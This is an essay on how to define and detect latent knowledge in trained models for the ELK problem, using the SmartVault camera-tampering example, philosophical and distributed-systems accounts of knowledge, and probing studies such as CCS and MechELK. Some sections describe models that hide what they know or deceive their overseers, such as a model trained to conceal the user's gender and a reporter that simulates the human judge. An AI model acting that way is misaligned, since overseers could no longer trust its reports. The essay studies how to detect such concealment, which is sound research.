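The demand for certainty is harder to carry over. Dretske keeps it from ruling out all knowledge by holding ordinary background conditions fixed. When we ask what we can learn from a measuring instrument's reading, we ignore the possibility that a prankster has tampered with the instrument. In the SmartVault, we can't hold the camera's reliability fixed, because a plan may involve tampering with the camera. And a predictor that put the probability of theft at 99% wouldn't have the information, in Dretske's sense, that there had been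 a theft, although its overseers would want to know about that estimate. Dretske also requires that what is known be true, while a reporter has to pass on the predictor's mistakes. His account of belief is therefore more useful for ELK than his account of knowledge.

### Effect on action

Flint's fourth definition identifies knowledge by how a system's actions come to depend on its surroundings, without mentioning beliefs. *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021) starts with a computer that is searching for a satellite and has enough power to send it only one message. At first, the computer's chance of success is about the same wherever the satellite is. As the computer gathers observations, it commits to an estimate of the satellite's position, so it would do badly if the satellite were somewhere else.

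We usually think of knowledge as making an agent more flexible, but in this example it makes the computer more dependent on the world being a certain way. Flint turned this into a test. Let an agent spend some time in one environment, then suddenly "kidnap" it and put it in another. Compare its performance there with how it would have done if it had been there from the start:

drop in performance = performance from the start − performance after the switch

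He would repeat this for many similar environments. The more the switch systematically harms the agent's performance, the more knowledge the agent had accumulated about the original environment.

Suppose a computer-driven go-kart uses a camera to plan its turns. If we freeze the world just as the kart enters a right turn and replace the turn with a left one, it will handle the left turn worse than it normally would, because it has already partly committed to going right. A cruder kart that drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects its course is unaffected by the switch, so it scores zero. Adding a hard drive that records all its sensor data wouldn't change its driving, so it would still score zero, and the data recorder is therefore no longer a counterexample.

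Flint's test may also count things as knowledge that aren't. By this test, a shoe that has moulded to its owner's foot has accumulated knowledge of that foot, because the shoe will fit someone else worse than if that person had worn it from new.

Flint worried more about cases the action test misses. Suppose a ship's crew draw an accurate chart of a coast, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the chart. No action ever depends on it, so examining the ship's performance won't reveal any knowledge on board. Flint thinks the ship did have knowledge, which was lost when it sank, even if it was always certain to sail into a fatal storm. Dretske could still say that the crew knew the shape of the coast from looking at it, but the action test can't count a belief as knowledge if it doesn't affect performance.

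One reader saw no problem and said that the ship had acquired information that was then lost. Flint replied that he would be concerned about a robot vacuum with a model of human psychology whether or not it acted on the model. That seems like the right response for people worried about deceptive AI, who would want to know what a model had learned before it used that knowledge.

But the argument for the ship seems to apply to the data recorder too. In the comments on *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, a reader pointed out that we could take the recorder out of the go-kart and find accurate recordings, just as we could board the ship and find an accurate chart. If an accurate record we can inspect is enough, both contain knowledge. The reader suggested that the real difference is how much computation it takes to get a usable answer from each.

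Another commenter thought we call the chart knowledge because we expect people nearby to be able to read it. Predicting that from the chart's atoms alone would sometimes give odd results. We would have to model those people as agents and work out who might read it.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposed a model based on what information allows an agent to do. A medieval smith who can't tell two kinds of iron apart has to treat them the same way. A note whose symbols differ according to the iron would let him treat each kind differently. Under this model, the ship's chart would count as knowledge even if nobody used it, because a captain who had it could steer differently along different coasts. But whether the chart gives someone useful options depends on who they are and where they want to go.

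### Knowledge relative to a goal

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher commenting on Flint's series, suggested starting with the most basic notion of knowledge and building up from it. In this sense, an object knows about anything with which it has mutual information, so the rock knows about us. An object also has a basic kind of know-how if it can take part successfully in a pattern, as a screw "knows how" to fit a threaded hole. It learns, relative to a goal, when experience increases the range of situations in which it achieves that goal.

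Demski then calls information accessible for a goal if it helps an object pursue that goal. Suppose something happens while you are asleep, and its only effect on you is a small rearrangement of your cells that you never notice. You have mutual information with the event, but the information isn't accessible for any significant goal of yours. The definition separates the rock from the computer while allowing that both carry information. Flint liked the approach's simplicity but pointed out that it now needs a definition of a goal.

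A commenter on Demski's *ELK Thought Dump* (2022) defined knowledge in terms of goals. A system contains knowledge if the agent who built it can use it to work out which actions lead to the outcomes the agent wants, and can thereby achieve its goals in the environments it is likely to face. By this definition, an address on a piece of paper in your office is still knowledge after you have forgotten it. A USB stick with blueprints for nuclear weapons contains no knowledge in an otherwise lifeless universe, where it holds information only in the way tree rings do.

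The commenter also used this to compare what different agents know. Alice knows something about cars if she can drive one to the shop for food, and she knows more if she can do it with a broken car. To compare her knowledge with Bob's, we would give Alice Bob's preferences, put her in many environments, and see how well she satisfied those preferences. The same method could show that she knew the location of a steel mine that would be useful to Clippy, an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips.

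Someone replied that this assumes we can already change Alice's goals while leaving her beliefs alone. To do that, we would have to know which parts of her are beliefs, which is close to what the definition was supposed to establish. The commenter agreed, and said the problem would have been obvious if they had imagined transferring knowledge between a bird and a dog. Another reader suggested testing Alice with a range of goals, so that the definition could also count things she knows but doesn't care about. This broadens the definition, but it still requires changing her goals separately from her beliefs.

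The reference to "the agent who built it" causes another problem in the SmartVault example. The developers who built the predictor can't use its information about the theft to choose a better plan, because they don't know how to extract it. Taken literally, the definition would imply that the predictor doesn't know about the theft until somebody solves ELK.

It seems better to treat the predictor itself as the agent. It is trained towards a measurable goal, predicting the footage accurately, so we can ask whether information about the diamond improves its predictions without first separating the network's beliefs from its desires. Two of Christiano and colleagues' seven signs are based on almost exactly this question. The sunken chart is still a problem, though, because the predictor may have worked out something that doesn't affect the footage it predicts.

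## Knowledge as what a machine's state rules out

A definition of knowledge used in computer science closely resembles Dretske's idea that a signal carries a fact only if it makes the fact certain. Network designers have to deal with lost and delayed messages, and they often explain their designs in terms of what each computer knows. For example, they might say that once the sender gets an acknowledgement, it knows the packet has arrived and can safely send the next one. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) set out to make such statements precise. Under the kind of definition they concentrated on, a machine knows a fact if its current state rules out every possibility in which the fact is false. Most later work on these systems has used this kind of definition, though Halpern and Moses didn't think any one definition was right for every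 purpose.

### Runs and local states

The textbook version comes from Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *Reasoning About Knowledge*. At any moment each machine is in some local state, which contains all the information it has access to. Everything else that matters belongs to the environment, which has a state of its own. A run is a complete history of how these states change, and a point (r, m) is moment m of run r. The system R is the set of all runs that could happen. If we add a rule for which basic facts are true at each point, we get what they call an interpreted system. Writing rᵢ(m) for machine i's local state at the point (r, m), and Kᵢφ for "machine i knows φ", the definition is

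Kᵢφ is true at (r, m) if and only if φ is true at every point (r′, m′) in R where r′ᵢ(m′) = rᵢ(m)

To find out whether a machine knows a fact, we look at every point, in any run, at which the machine is in the same state as now. It knows the fact if and only if the fact is true at all of those points.

Fagin and colleagues illustrate this with a sender that transmits one bit, 0 or 1, to a receiver over a line that can lose messages in either direction. The sender repeats the bit until it gets an acknowledgement, and the receiver keeps sending acknowledgements once it has the bit. The receiver has three possible states: nothing yet, received 0 and received 1. Whenever its state is "received 1", the sender's bit is 1, so the receiver knows the bit. But its state is the same whether or not its acknowledgements get through, so it never knows that the sender has received one.

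Stanley Rosenschein developed the same idea for robots. His situated-automata approach defines what a machine knows by how its state relates to the state of its surroundings. The usual view at the time, as described in *Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics* (Rosenschein 1985), was that a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence that states the fact or can derive one from other stored sentences. In *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties*, Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986) applied the situated-automata approach to digital circuits, starting from single logic gates, and showed that a machine could satisfy the usual logic of knowledge without storing any formulas.

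*Rosenschein and Kaelbling* (1994), a short overview of their work, gives the example of a programmer who specifies that it is raining whenever a certain input bit is on, that the ground is wet whenever it is raining, and that wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out. The programmer then asks for an output bit that is on only if the ground is wet, and a compiler turns the specification and the request into a very simple circuit. When the output bit is on, the circuit carries the information that the ground is wet, but it contains no symbol for "ground" and no rule about rain. This way of defining knowledge is promising for neural networks, because their activations don't contain sentences either.

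### The vault in four cases

Suppose the diamond is present or absent, and the camera either works correctly or plays a loop that always shows a diamond. The machine's local state is just the picture it receives.

| Diamond | Camera | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Honest | Diamond |
| Present | Looped | Diamond |
| Absent | Honest | Empty pedestal |
| Absent | Looped | Diamond |

Three of the four cases produce a picture of a diamond, and in one of them the diamond is gone. A machine that sees a diamond therefore doesn't know the diamond is there, even when it is there and the camera is not looped. The machine does know the weaker fact that either the diamond is there or the camera is looped, because this is true in all three cases. If it sees an empty pedestal, only one case is left, so it knows that the diamond is gone and the camera is not looped.

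Now suppose we decide that nobody can tamper with the camera, and delete the two looped cases from our list of what could happen. Only one case with a picture of a diamond remains, so a machine whose picture shows a diamond now knows the diamond is there. The machine gained this knowledge only because we changed our list, while its circuits, picture and behaviour stayed the same.

Fagin and colleagues describe the same effect in a knowledge base, a program that takes in facts and answers questions about them. Suppose the program's informant always begins with p if p is true. The program then knows whether p is true once it receives the first fact, because any first fact other than p rules p out. Without this convention, the program could be in the same state and not know whether p is true.

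They also say that such a program should answer "yes" if it knows a claim is true, "no" if it knows the claim is false, and "I don't know" otherwise. This rule looks like the exact success condition that ELK lacks, but it would make what counts as an honest answer depend on our choice of runs. In the four-case vault, a reporter that followed the rule would say "I don't know" whenever the footage showed a diamond. If we deleted the looped cases, it would have to say "yes" instead.

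### What counts as a network's local state

Halpern and Moses let the analyst choose how much of a machine's situation to count: its complete history, its current state, the contents of its memory or just its current place in the program. A more detailed choice can only add knowledge, because it distinguishes points that a less detailed choice treats as the same.

Suppose the machine's state in the vault example includes its planned actions as well as the camera image, and only one particular command can loop the camera feed. The machine is then in a different state when the feed is looped than when it is real. If the image shows a diamond and the planned actions don't include that command, then on this definition the machine knows the diamond is there, even if nothing inside it has computed what the command does.

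For a neural network, the machine's state could be the input, the activations in one layer or all the activations. The definition has the same problem as mutual information. The activations can't rule out anything that the input doesn't, so by this definition the SmartVault's overseers, who have the same input, know everything the predictor knows.

The definition might still tell us something about the network if some layers discarded information, since it would then assign those layers less knowledge than the input. But language models discard very little in this sense. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in a standard kind of language model, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last position in the text. Collisions occur only at exceptional settings of the weights, which random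 initialisation has zero probability of producing and ordinary training doesn't reach. They also ran billions of tests on six models and found no collisions. One can still force a collision by hand, for example by giving two words identical starting vectors, and the proof doesn't cover models whose numbers have been rounded to save memory.

For these models, it therefore makes no difference whether we take the state to be the prompt, a whole layer or just the final activations. The model is in the same state at two points only if it has received the same prompt at both. By this definition, it "knows" everything the prompt settles, including how often the letter e occurs in a very long prompt. We could find out whether it knows some fact about the world without looking at the network, by checking whether the prompt settles that fact in all the runs we have chosen.

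The model that Cywiński and colleagues trained to hide the user's gender shows why this problem is serious. When that model and the original receive the same prompt, by this definition both know that the user is female if only women send that prompt in the runs we have chosen, and neither knows it if a man might send it. Yet the fine-tuned model uses the user's gender to answer and the original doesn't, so a definition of knowledge should distinguish them.

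We could try to fix the definition by counting the weights as part of the local state and including different training histories among the runs. If developers always trained the model for its user's actual gender, the fine-tuned weights would occur only in runs with a female user, while the original weights would occur in runs with female users and runs with male users. The definition would then give the right answer, but only because we assumed, in choosing the runs, that developers train the model this way.

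Another option is to treat parts of the network as separate machines. Halpern and Moses say that a group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who saw all its members' states would know it. This handles Varma's one-time pad, because the part of a network that stores the encrypted message and the part that stores the key have distributed knowledge of the message. But the definition doesn't specify which parts to treat as machines, and if we take the whole network, it again counts as knowing everything the prompt settles.

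### Who chooses the runs

Fagin and colleagues leave the choice of runs to the system's designer or analyst, who presumably has a model of what can happen. This is reasonable for the systems they had in mind. *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (2025) uses interpreted systems to study how machines can reach agreement when some of them may fail. The designers of a consensus protocol have to decide which failures it should survive, and that decision determines the runs.

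It is much less clear what the runs should be for a predictor. If we use the situations in its training data, and these contain no tampering, the predictor will count as knowing the diamond is there whenever the footage shows it. When a new plan loops the camera, the real run isn't in our set, and we would credit the predictor with knowing something false.

We could instead include every physically possible run. Some would contain perfect fakes or bizarre sensor faults, so the predictor would know almost nothing about the vault. Dretske avoided a similar result by holding background conditions fixed, which amounts to deleting runs.

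The most natural choice for ELK would be the runs that the predictor itself treats as possible. If it has inferred that a plan will loop the camera, we want to exclude the runs in which the camera shows what is really happening, and if it has never represented looping as a possibility, we want to exclude the looped runs. But to identify the runs it treats as possible, we would first have to know what the predictor believes. Its output is only a partial guide, because it predicts the footage and leaves open what is happening behind it.

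### Mistakes and probabilities

Under this definition, a machine can't know something false. It knows a fact only if the fact holds at every point where the machine is in its current state, and the point where the machine actually is must be one of these. A predictor fooled by a trick would therefore have no false knowledge for an honest reporter to pass on. The definition would imply only that the predictor didn't know where the diamond was.

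Halpern and Moses also give a way to describe false beliefs. Suppose a machine behaves as if only some of the runs in R were possible. Its beliefs may be false, but it will never find out as long as every history it could have in R also occurs in the smaller set. Halpern and Moses call such beliefs internally knowledge consistent. In the vault, let the smaller set contain only the two honest cases. Both possible pictures occur there, so the machine can keep believing that the camera is honest whatever it sees. When a thief loops the camera and takes the diamond, the machine falsely believes the diamond is still there.

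That seems a good description of a fooled predictor, and of a fooled human onlooker too. But it requires a second set of runs, and the definition doesn't say how to find them in a trained network. Fagin and colleagues have the same problem when they allow their knowledge base's informant to be wrong. They write the situations the informant considers possible into the informant's state, and the informant has false beliefs when the real situation isn't among them. Someone building a machine by hand can supply that list of situations, but with a trained network we are trying to discover it.

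Uncertainty is a problem for similar reasons. A single exception among a million points is enough to prevent knowledge, so this definition is as strict as Dretske's about a predictor that is almost sure of a theft. Halpern and Moses mention that one could assign probabilities to the runs, and Teleos Research's *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* reports an extension of situated automata to probabilistic information. But if the analyst supplies the probabilities, they needn't match the predictor's own estimate.

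### Wires, rocks and facts nobody can use

The definition's strength is that it is exact. Once we have fixed the runs and the local states, whether a machine knows something is a mathematical question, and we don't have to decide whether the machine has a mind. It also implies that very simple things know a lot. Fagin and colleagues accept this, writing that it is useful to ascribe knowledge "even to wires". Halpern and Moses point out that a machine with only one possible state still knows every fact that is true throughout the system. By this definition, if the vault has a door in every run, a rock on its floor knows that the vault has a door. The rock knows nothing about anything that varies if we ignore its microscopic state, but whether to ignore it is again our choice.

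The machine also need not be able to use what it knows. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, call this notion of knowledge external, meaning that a designer uses it to reason about the system, and say that a machine cannot answer questions based on such knowledge. A recorder whose footage could only have come from a theft knows about the theft, even if it cannot analyse the footage. The definition also implies logical omniscience, which means that the machine, unrealistically, knows everything that follows from what it knows. Halpern and Moses acknowledge that we often have to consider a machine's computing power if we want its knowledge to match what it can do.

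Crediting machines with too much knowledge is useful for proving that a task is impossible. Halpern and Moses often let machines use their complete histories for this purpose, because if machines can't do a task with that much knowledge, they can't do it at all. Likewise, if the same footage and actions can occur both with the diamond and without it, no reporter that relies only on the predictor's computation can always be right, and its errors in such cases aren't evidence that it is hiding the answer. But ELK is about cases where the input does settle whether the diamond is there, and in those cases we can't use the definition to determine whether the predictor has worked out the answer.

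### Attempts to apply the idea to trained models

No one seems to have published an attempt to work out what a trained network knows, in this sense, from its activations. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) applies the definition to systems made of several AI agents. It treats each agent's local state as what arrives on its input wires, and works out which kinds of shared knowledge a given wiring diagram allows. This is close to how Halpern and Moses used the idea for computers, and it doesn't involve looking inside any of the agents.

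*Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) comes closer. It maps each state of a network to a set of logical interpretations, which are ways the world might be, and combines these sets to get the network's beliefs. As in an interpreted system, the network believes a claim if it is true in every remaining interpretation. Those interpretations don't have to include the real world, so the network can be wrong. But the result depends on the encoding function that assigns interpretations to states. To apply this to the SmartVault, a developer would need to know the right encoding, and finding it is most of the ELK problem.

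*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) instead proposes tacit knowledge as a middle ground between knowing a rule explicitly and merely behaving in accordance with it. A neural network can't know rules explicitly, as an old-fashioned expert system does, because it doesn't look them up in a database, but matching behaviour alone seems too weak to count as knowledge. Tacit knowledge depends on the structure inside the network that causes and explains its behaviour.

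## Information that can be read off and information the model uses

A probe can recover a fact from a model's activations even if the model doesn't know it. The activations may contain only the information needed to compute the answer, and the probe does the computation. Or they may contain the answer, but only as a byproduct that the model doesn't use. Researchers have designed tests for both problems, and most of the early ones used grammar, where people know the right answers.

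### Did the probe do the work itself?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. The probes chose among 45 labels, such as singular noun. For comparison, Hewitt and Liang invented a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 and kept it the same in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can only get them right by memorising which label goes with which word. They called the gap between the two scores selectivity:

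selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network was barely better at the real task but much better at memorising, so its high score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered part-of-speech accuracy by only 0.1 points.

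Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, but the test may be less reliable than that. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objected in 2020 that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case where the test seemed to give the wrong result. A method that probes a model by prompting it reached 74.5% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective method, although the paper's other comparisons had suggested the opposite. The test assumes that activations contain no information about the random labels, but activations usually identify the word, and the word determines the label.

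Researchers still use control tasks, choosing labels to test for the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Transplants from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC on one model and 0.26 on the other.

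*Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) describes a more principled way to separate the model's contribution from the probe's. Jin and Rinard trained a language model on short programs that steer a robot around a grid. The training text included the robot's starting and final states but none of the states in between. They trained one probe to read the in-between states from the model's activations, and another to read the states the robot would have passed through if the commands had meant something else. Both probes get the same activations and have to learn a set of rules. Jin and Rinard proved that if the altered rules are suitably easy to learn, higher accuracy on the real states means that the model's training contributed to the result, and they found this higher accuracy in their model. The method requires knowing what would have happened under different rules, which is easy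 for a toy programming language but much harder for questions such as whether a thief has stolen a diamond.

### Removing a property

None of these controls shows whether the model uses the information a probe finds. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this by removing the information and checking whether the model got worse. They used BERT, another early language model, which predicts words in a passage. They trained a linear probe for a property and deleted the directions it used from the activations. They then trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process until the probes did little better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they had BERT predict words from the altered activations.

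Deleting anything may hurt a model, so they also deleted the same number of random directions. These are some of their results for BERT's last layer, in per cent:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Words right before removal | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named people, places and so on | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
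| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

BERT evidently relied on parts of speech. But it performed slightly better after information about where phrases start was removed, even though a probe could recover that information with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing the most common label. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property reduced BERT's performance.

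The row for grammatical relations shows how removal can mislead. Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 directions to erase these relations, and deleting 738 random directions did nearly as much damage. They also gave the erased property back to the model and retrained its final step. Accuracy then recovered fully for parts of speech but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the procedure had probably removed other information too.

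A removal that does no harm is also hard to interpret. The method erases only what a linear probe can find, and later layers can sometimes rebuild what was erased. When Elazar and colleagues removed parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. BERT may also have finished using the phrase boundaries before the last layer. So if we erased information about the theft from one layer of the predictor and the predicted footage stayed the same, we couldn't conclude that the predictor didn't know about the theft.

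### Changing activations and watching the output

Researchers can replace information instead of erasing it. In activation patching, they run a model on a source input and a target input, copy some activations from the source run into the target run, and check whether the target's output moves towards the source's.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared what probes could decode with what affected the answer in an image model they had trained to count objects. They took an image of two objects and an image of only one of them, and copied the shared object's activation from the first to the second. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from 1 to 2, although probes could recover little about the total from those activations. In the final layers, probes recovered the total more than 90% of the time, but copying the activations had no effect. Probing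 alone would therefore have misidentified the layers where these activations affect the answer.

Patching alone would also have been misleading. When the source image had three objects and the target had one, copying the shared object's activation raised the answer to 2 but never to 3, so the activation influenced the answer without containing the correct count. Huang and Chang conclude that patching shows which parts of a network affect the output, but not whether those parts carry reliable information about the task.

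Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, asked a similar question about truth. They gave Gemma-2-9B factual statements and instructed it to mislabel them as true or false. They split the model's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses each set of activations as a combination of a few features out of thousands. They then ranked the features by how closely they lined up with an existing truth probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

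Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. In a repeat of the experiment with five random seeds, the gap was smaller, averaging 10.5% for shared features and 5.9% for probe-only ones, but the order was the same every time.

Even removing shared features didn't make the model more accurate than it had been under the instruction to deceive, when it was right 40% of the time. In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 of these features changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 from "false" to "true". Tiwari and colleagues describe this as control over the output, not restored honesty. A developer who saw only that many answers changed might have concluded that the intervention had made the model honest.

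We also can't tell from high probe accuracy where to intervene. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on an image-and-text model had perfect accuracy at all 32 layers, but interventions worked best at layer 5.

### Interventions that change too much or too little

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Jacqueline Harding, 2023) gives an example of an intervention that seems to prove that a model uses certain information but doesn't prove it. Suppose BERT correctly prefers "waves" to "wave" for the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us". To test whether it uses information about which nouns are singular, we erase that information, and BERT then rates "waves" and "wave" about equally. But the same activations also encode the structure of the sentence, and our intervention may have scrambled that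 too. BERT might then have lost track of which noun goes with the verb, which would produce the same result.

An intervention can also change too little. If the network stores a fact in two ways and we erase only one, the output may stay the same even though the model uses the fact. This is especially likely when the intervention is designed to change one probe's output, since it may do that and leave the information intact. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* addresses this by training separate probes, on separate data, that are not used in the intervention. One set tests whether the target property has changed, and another tests whether other properties have stayed the same.

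These checks only cover properties somebody thought of. For a question like "is the diamond still there?", we would want to hold fixed everything else the predictor tracks about the room, including things people have no words for.

### Searching for truth without labels

Training a probe in the usual way requires labels, and in the SmartVault people can't label the plans that matter most. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. They reasoned that a model's representation of truth should be logically consistent, and that few other features would be. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the activations for both and subtracts the average for all "Yes" statements or all "No" statements,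 so that a probe can't simply detect the last word. It then looks for a linear probe that gives the statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ with a low value of

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by assigning 0.5 to every statement, but the second term would then be 0.25. Both terms are zero only if one statement gets probability 1 and the other gets 0.

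CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards particular answers. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This reduced one model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS's accuracy on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seems to have had knowledge that its answers didn't reflect.

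However, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that this kind of consistency isn't unique to knowledge. For any yes-or-no feature of a question, h, such as whether it contains the word "banana", a probe can answer p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. If the word is there, p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0, and if it isn't, p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1. The CCS loss is zero in both cases, so minimizing it doesn't favor a probe that tracks truth over one that detects "banana".

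The proof shows only that such probes exist. They might not be linear, or training might not find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested this experimentally. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Accuracy at classifying the reviews as positive or negative fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of the CCS probes identified the added word perfectly. In another version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion. When the prompt described only Alice's general outlook, not her opinion on each question, almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on the questions that outlook affected.

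In all these cases the probe seems to have found whichever feature was most prominent. The consistency requirement may have contributed little even in the original experiments. Farquhar and colleagues cite an analysis in which simply taking the direction of greatest variation between paired statements was about 97% as effective as CCS.

The result about Alice matters most for ELK, because a human judge's opinions can be consistent too. If a judge thinks the diamond is there, she also rejects the statement that it isn't. The direct translator and the human simulator can therefore both get a perfect score from CCS, and we would need another reason to think the predictor's own view is more prominent. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to affect future unsupervised methods as well, because models can represent what people know.

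### Harding's three conditions

Harding drew on this work to set three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property, relative to a particular task. The conditions come from the philosophy of cognitive science, and Harding defines each in terms of an experiment.

**Information.** The activations must carry information about the property. We can show this by training a probe that predicts it well on new examples.

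**Use.** The system must use that information to do the task. To test this, we make the activations less informative about the property while leaving other properties alone. The output should then get worse in the way we would expect from losing that information. For example, if BERT gave 99% to "is" and 1% to "are", and we erase the information about whether the subject is singular, it should move towards 50% each. If it switches to "was" instead, we have probably damaged something else.

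To represent a property, the activations must also be able to misrepresent it. Suppose BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and we think this is because its activations represent "waltzes" as a verb. If we correct the activations to represent it as a noun, BERT should become more likely to accept the sentence.

We have to test whether the model uses the information without knowing how the rest of the network reads it. Harding treats probes as stand-ins for the ways the network might read it, and requires the intervention to reduce how much every plausible and successful probe can recover. No experiment can check every such probe, so she recommends training several and accepting that the evidence is a matter of degree.

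This clearly improves on the physical definitions, because Flint's rock and the go-kart's unused hard drive both fail the requirement that the information be used. Harding's account also allows for mistakes, which interpreted systems could do only by adding a second set of runs.

Some philosophers, such as Yetman (2025) in *Representation in large language models*, think the conditions ask for too much. Yetman would drop the misrepresentation condition. He points out that an inaccurate representation needn't lead to failure, since a map of Toronto with accurate highways and wrong streets works as well as a perfect map for a driver who keeps to the highways. An accurate map can also lead to reliable failure if someone holds it upside down. He also objects to defining representation separately for each task, because having a map should explain how someone gets between any two places in the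 city. A definition for ELK still has to specify when the predictor is mistaken, even if Yetman is right that we can identify a representation without finding an error.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain why it is hard to say when a representation is wrong. If a horse in poor light activates the same state as a dog, we could say that the state represents dogs and misrepresents the horse, or that it represents dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light and is correct both times. Correlation fits both readings equally well. One influential answer, which they discuss with some sympathy, is to look at what the state is for and how the rest of the system uses it.

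In the SmartVault, that answer can give the wrong result. Suppose a feature in the predictor is active for real diamonds and also for a perfect fake. It could represent "diamond", and be wrong about the fake, or "thing that looks like a diamond on camera", and be right about both. The footage is the same for a real diamond and a perfect fake, so the prediction task doesn't reward telling them apart, though this is the distinction people most want the predictor to make. Correcting the feature wouldn't improve the forecast, so Harding's test wouldn't count its response to the fake as misrepresentation. ARC's requirement that a feature lower the loss has the same problem.

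### The MechELK definition

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, offer one of the few explicit mathematical definitions of latent knowledge in a language model. Take a question x with a right answer y* and several wrong ones. Add each candidate answer y to the question, run the model, and record the activations h(x, y) at some layer. The model has latent knowledge of the right answer if it answers the question wrongly, and there is a layer and a linear function φ such that

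φ(h(x, y*)) > φ(h(x, y)) for every wrong answer y

A linear function here multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results. The definition captures the idea that the model contains the right answer in a form that is easy to read. But it is a very weak requirement when applied to a single question.

Each candidate's activations can be treated as a point. The convex hull of the wrong answers is the set of all weighted averages of their points, which is a filled-in triangle when there are three wrong answers. If the right answer's point is inside the hull, its score is a weighted average of the wrong answers' scores, so it can't be higher than all of them and no suitable φ exists.

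If the right answer's point h* is outside the triangle, a suitable φ exists. Let p be the point of the triangle closest to h*, and let φ measure how far a point lies in the direction from p to h*. No point in the triangle is further in that direction than p, because otherwise we could get closer to h* by moving from p towards that point. But h* is further than p, so φ gives the right answer the highest score.

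In two dimensions, the right answer can easily fall inside the triangle formed by three wrong answers, and then no linear function ranks it first. This happens if the wrong answers are at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) and the right answer is at (0.5, 0.5). If a third dimension puts the wrong answers at 0 and the right answer at 0.1, that number alone is enough to rank the right answer first. Park and colleagues give an example with 4,096 dimensions and four answers. Unless the four points happen to lie in one plane, which would be a rare coincidence, no answer is inside the triangle formed by the others. Then for every answer, including the wrong ones, some linear function ranks it first. With only two answers, such functions exist whenever the two points differ, and Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the points almost always differ.

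So by this definition, a model counts as having latent knowledge of the answer to practically every question it gets wrong. It would also count as having latent knowledge of a wrong answer if we labeled that answer correct.

Requiring one function to work for many facts helps less than one might expect. Each question with four answers imposes three inequalities, because the right answer must score higher than each wrong one. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear function can satisfy any 4,096 such inequalities as long as the differences between the right and wrong points are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. That is enough for 1,365 questions, and the largest of the three benchmarks in *MechELK* has 1,200. One function could therefore rank the right answers first on all 1,200, and another could do the same for answers chosen at random, which is the problem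 that control tasks expose.

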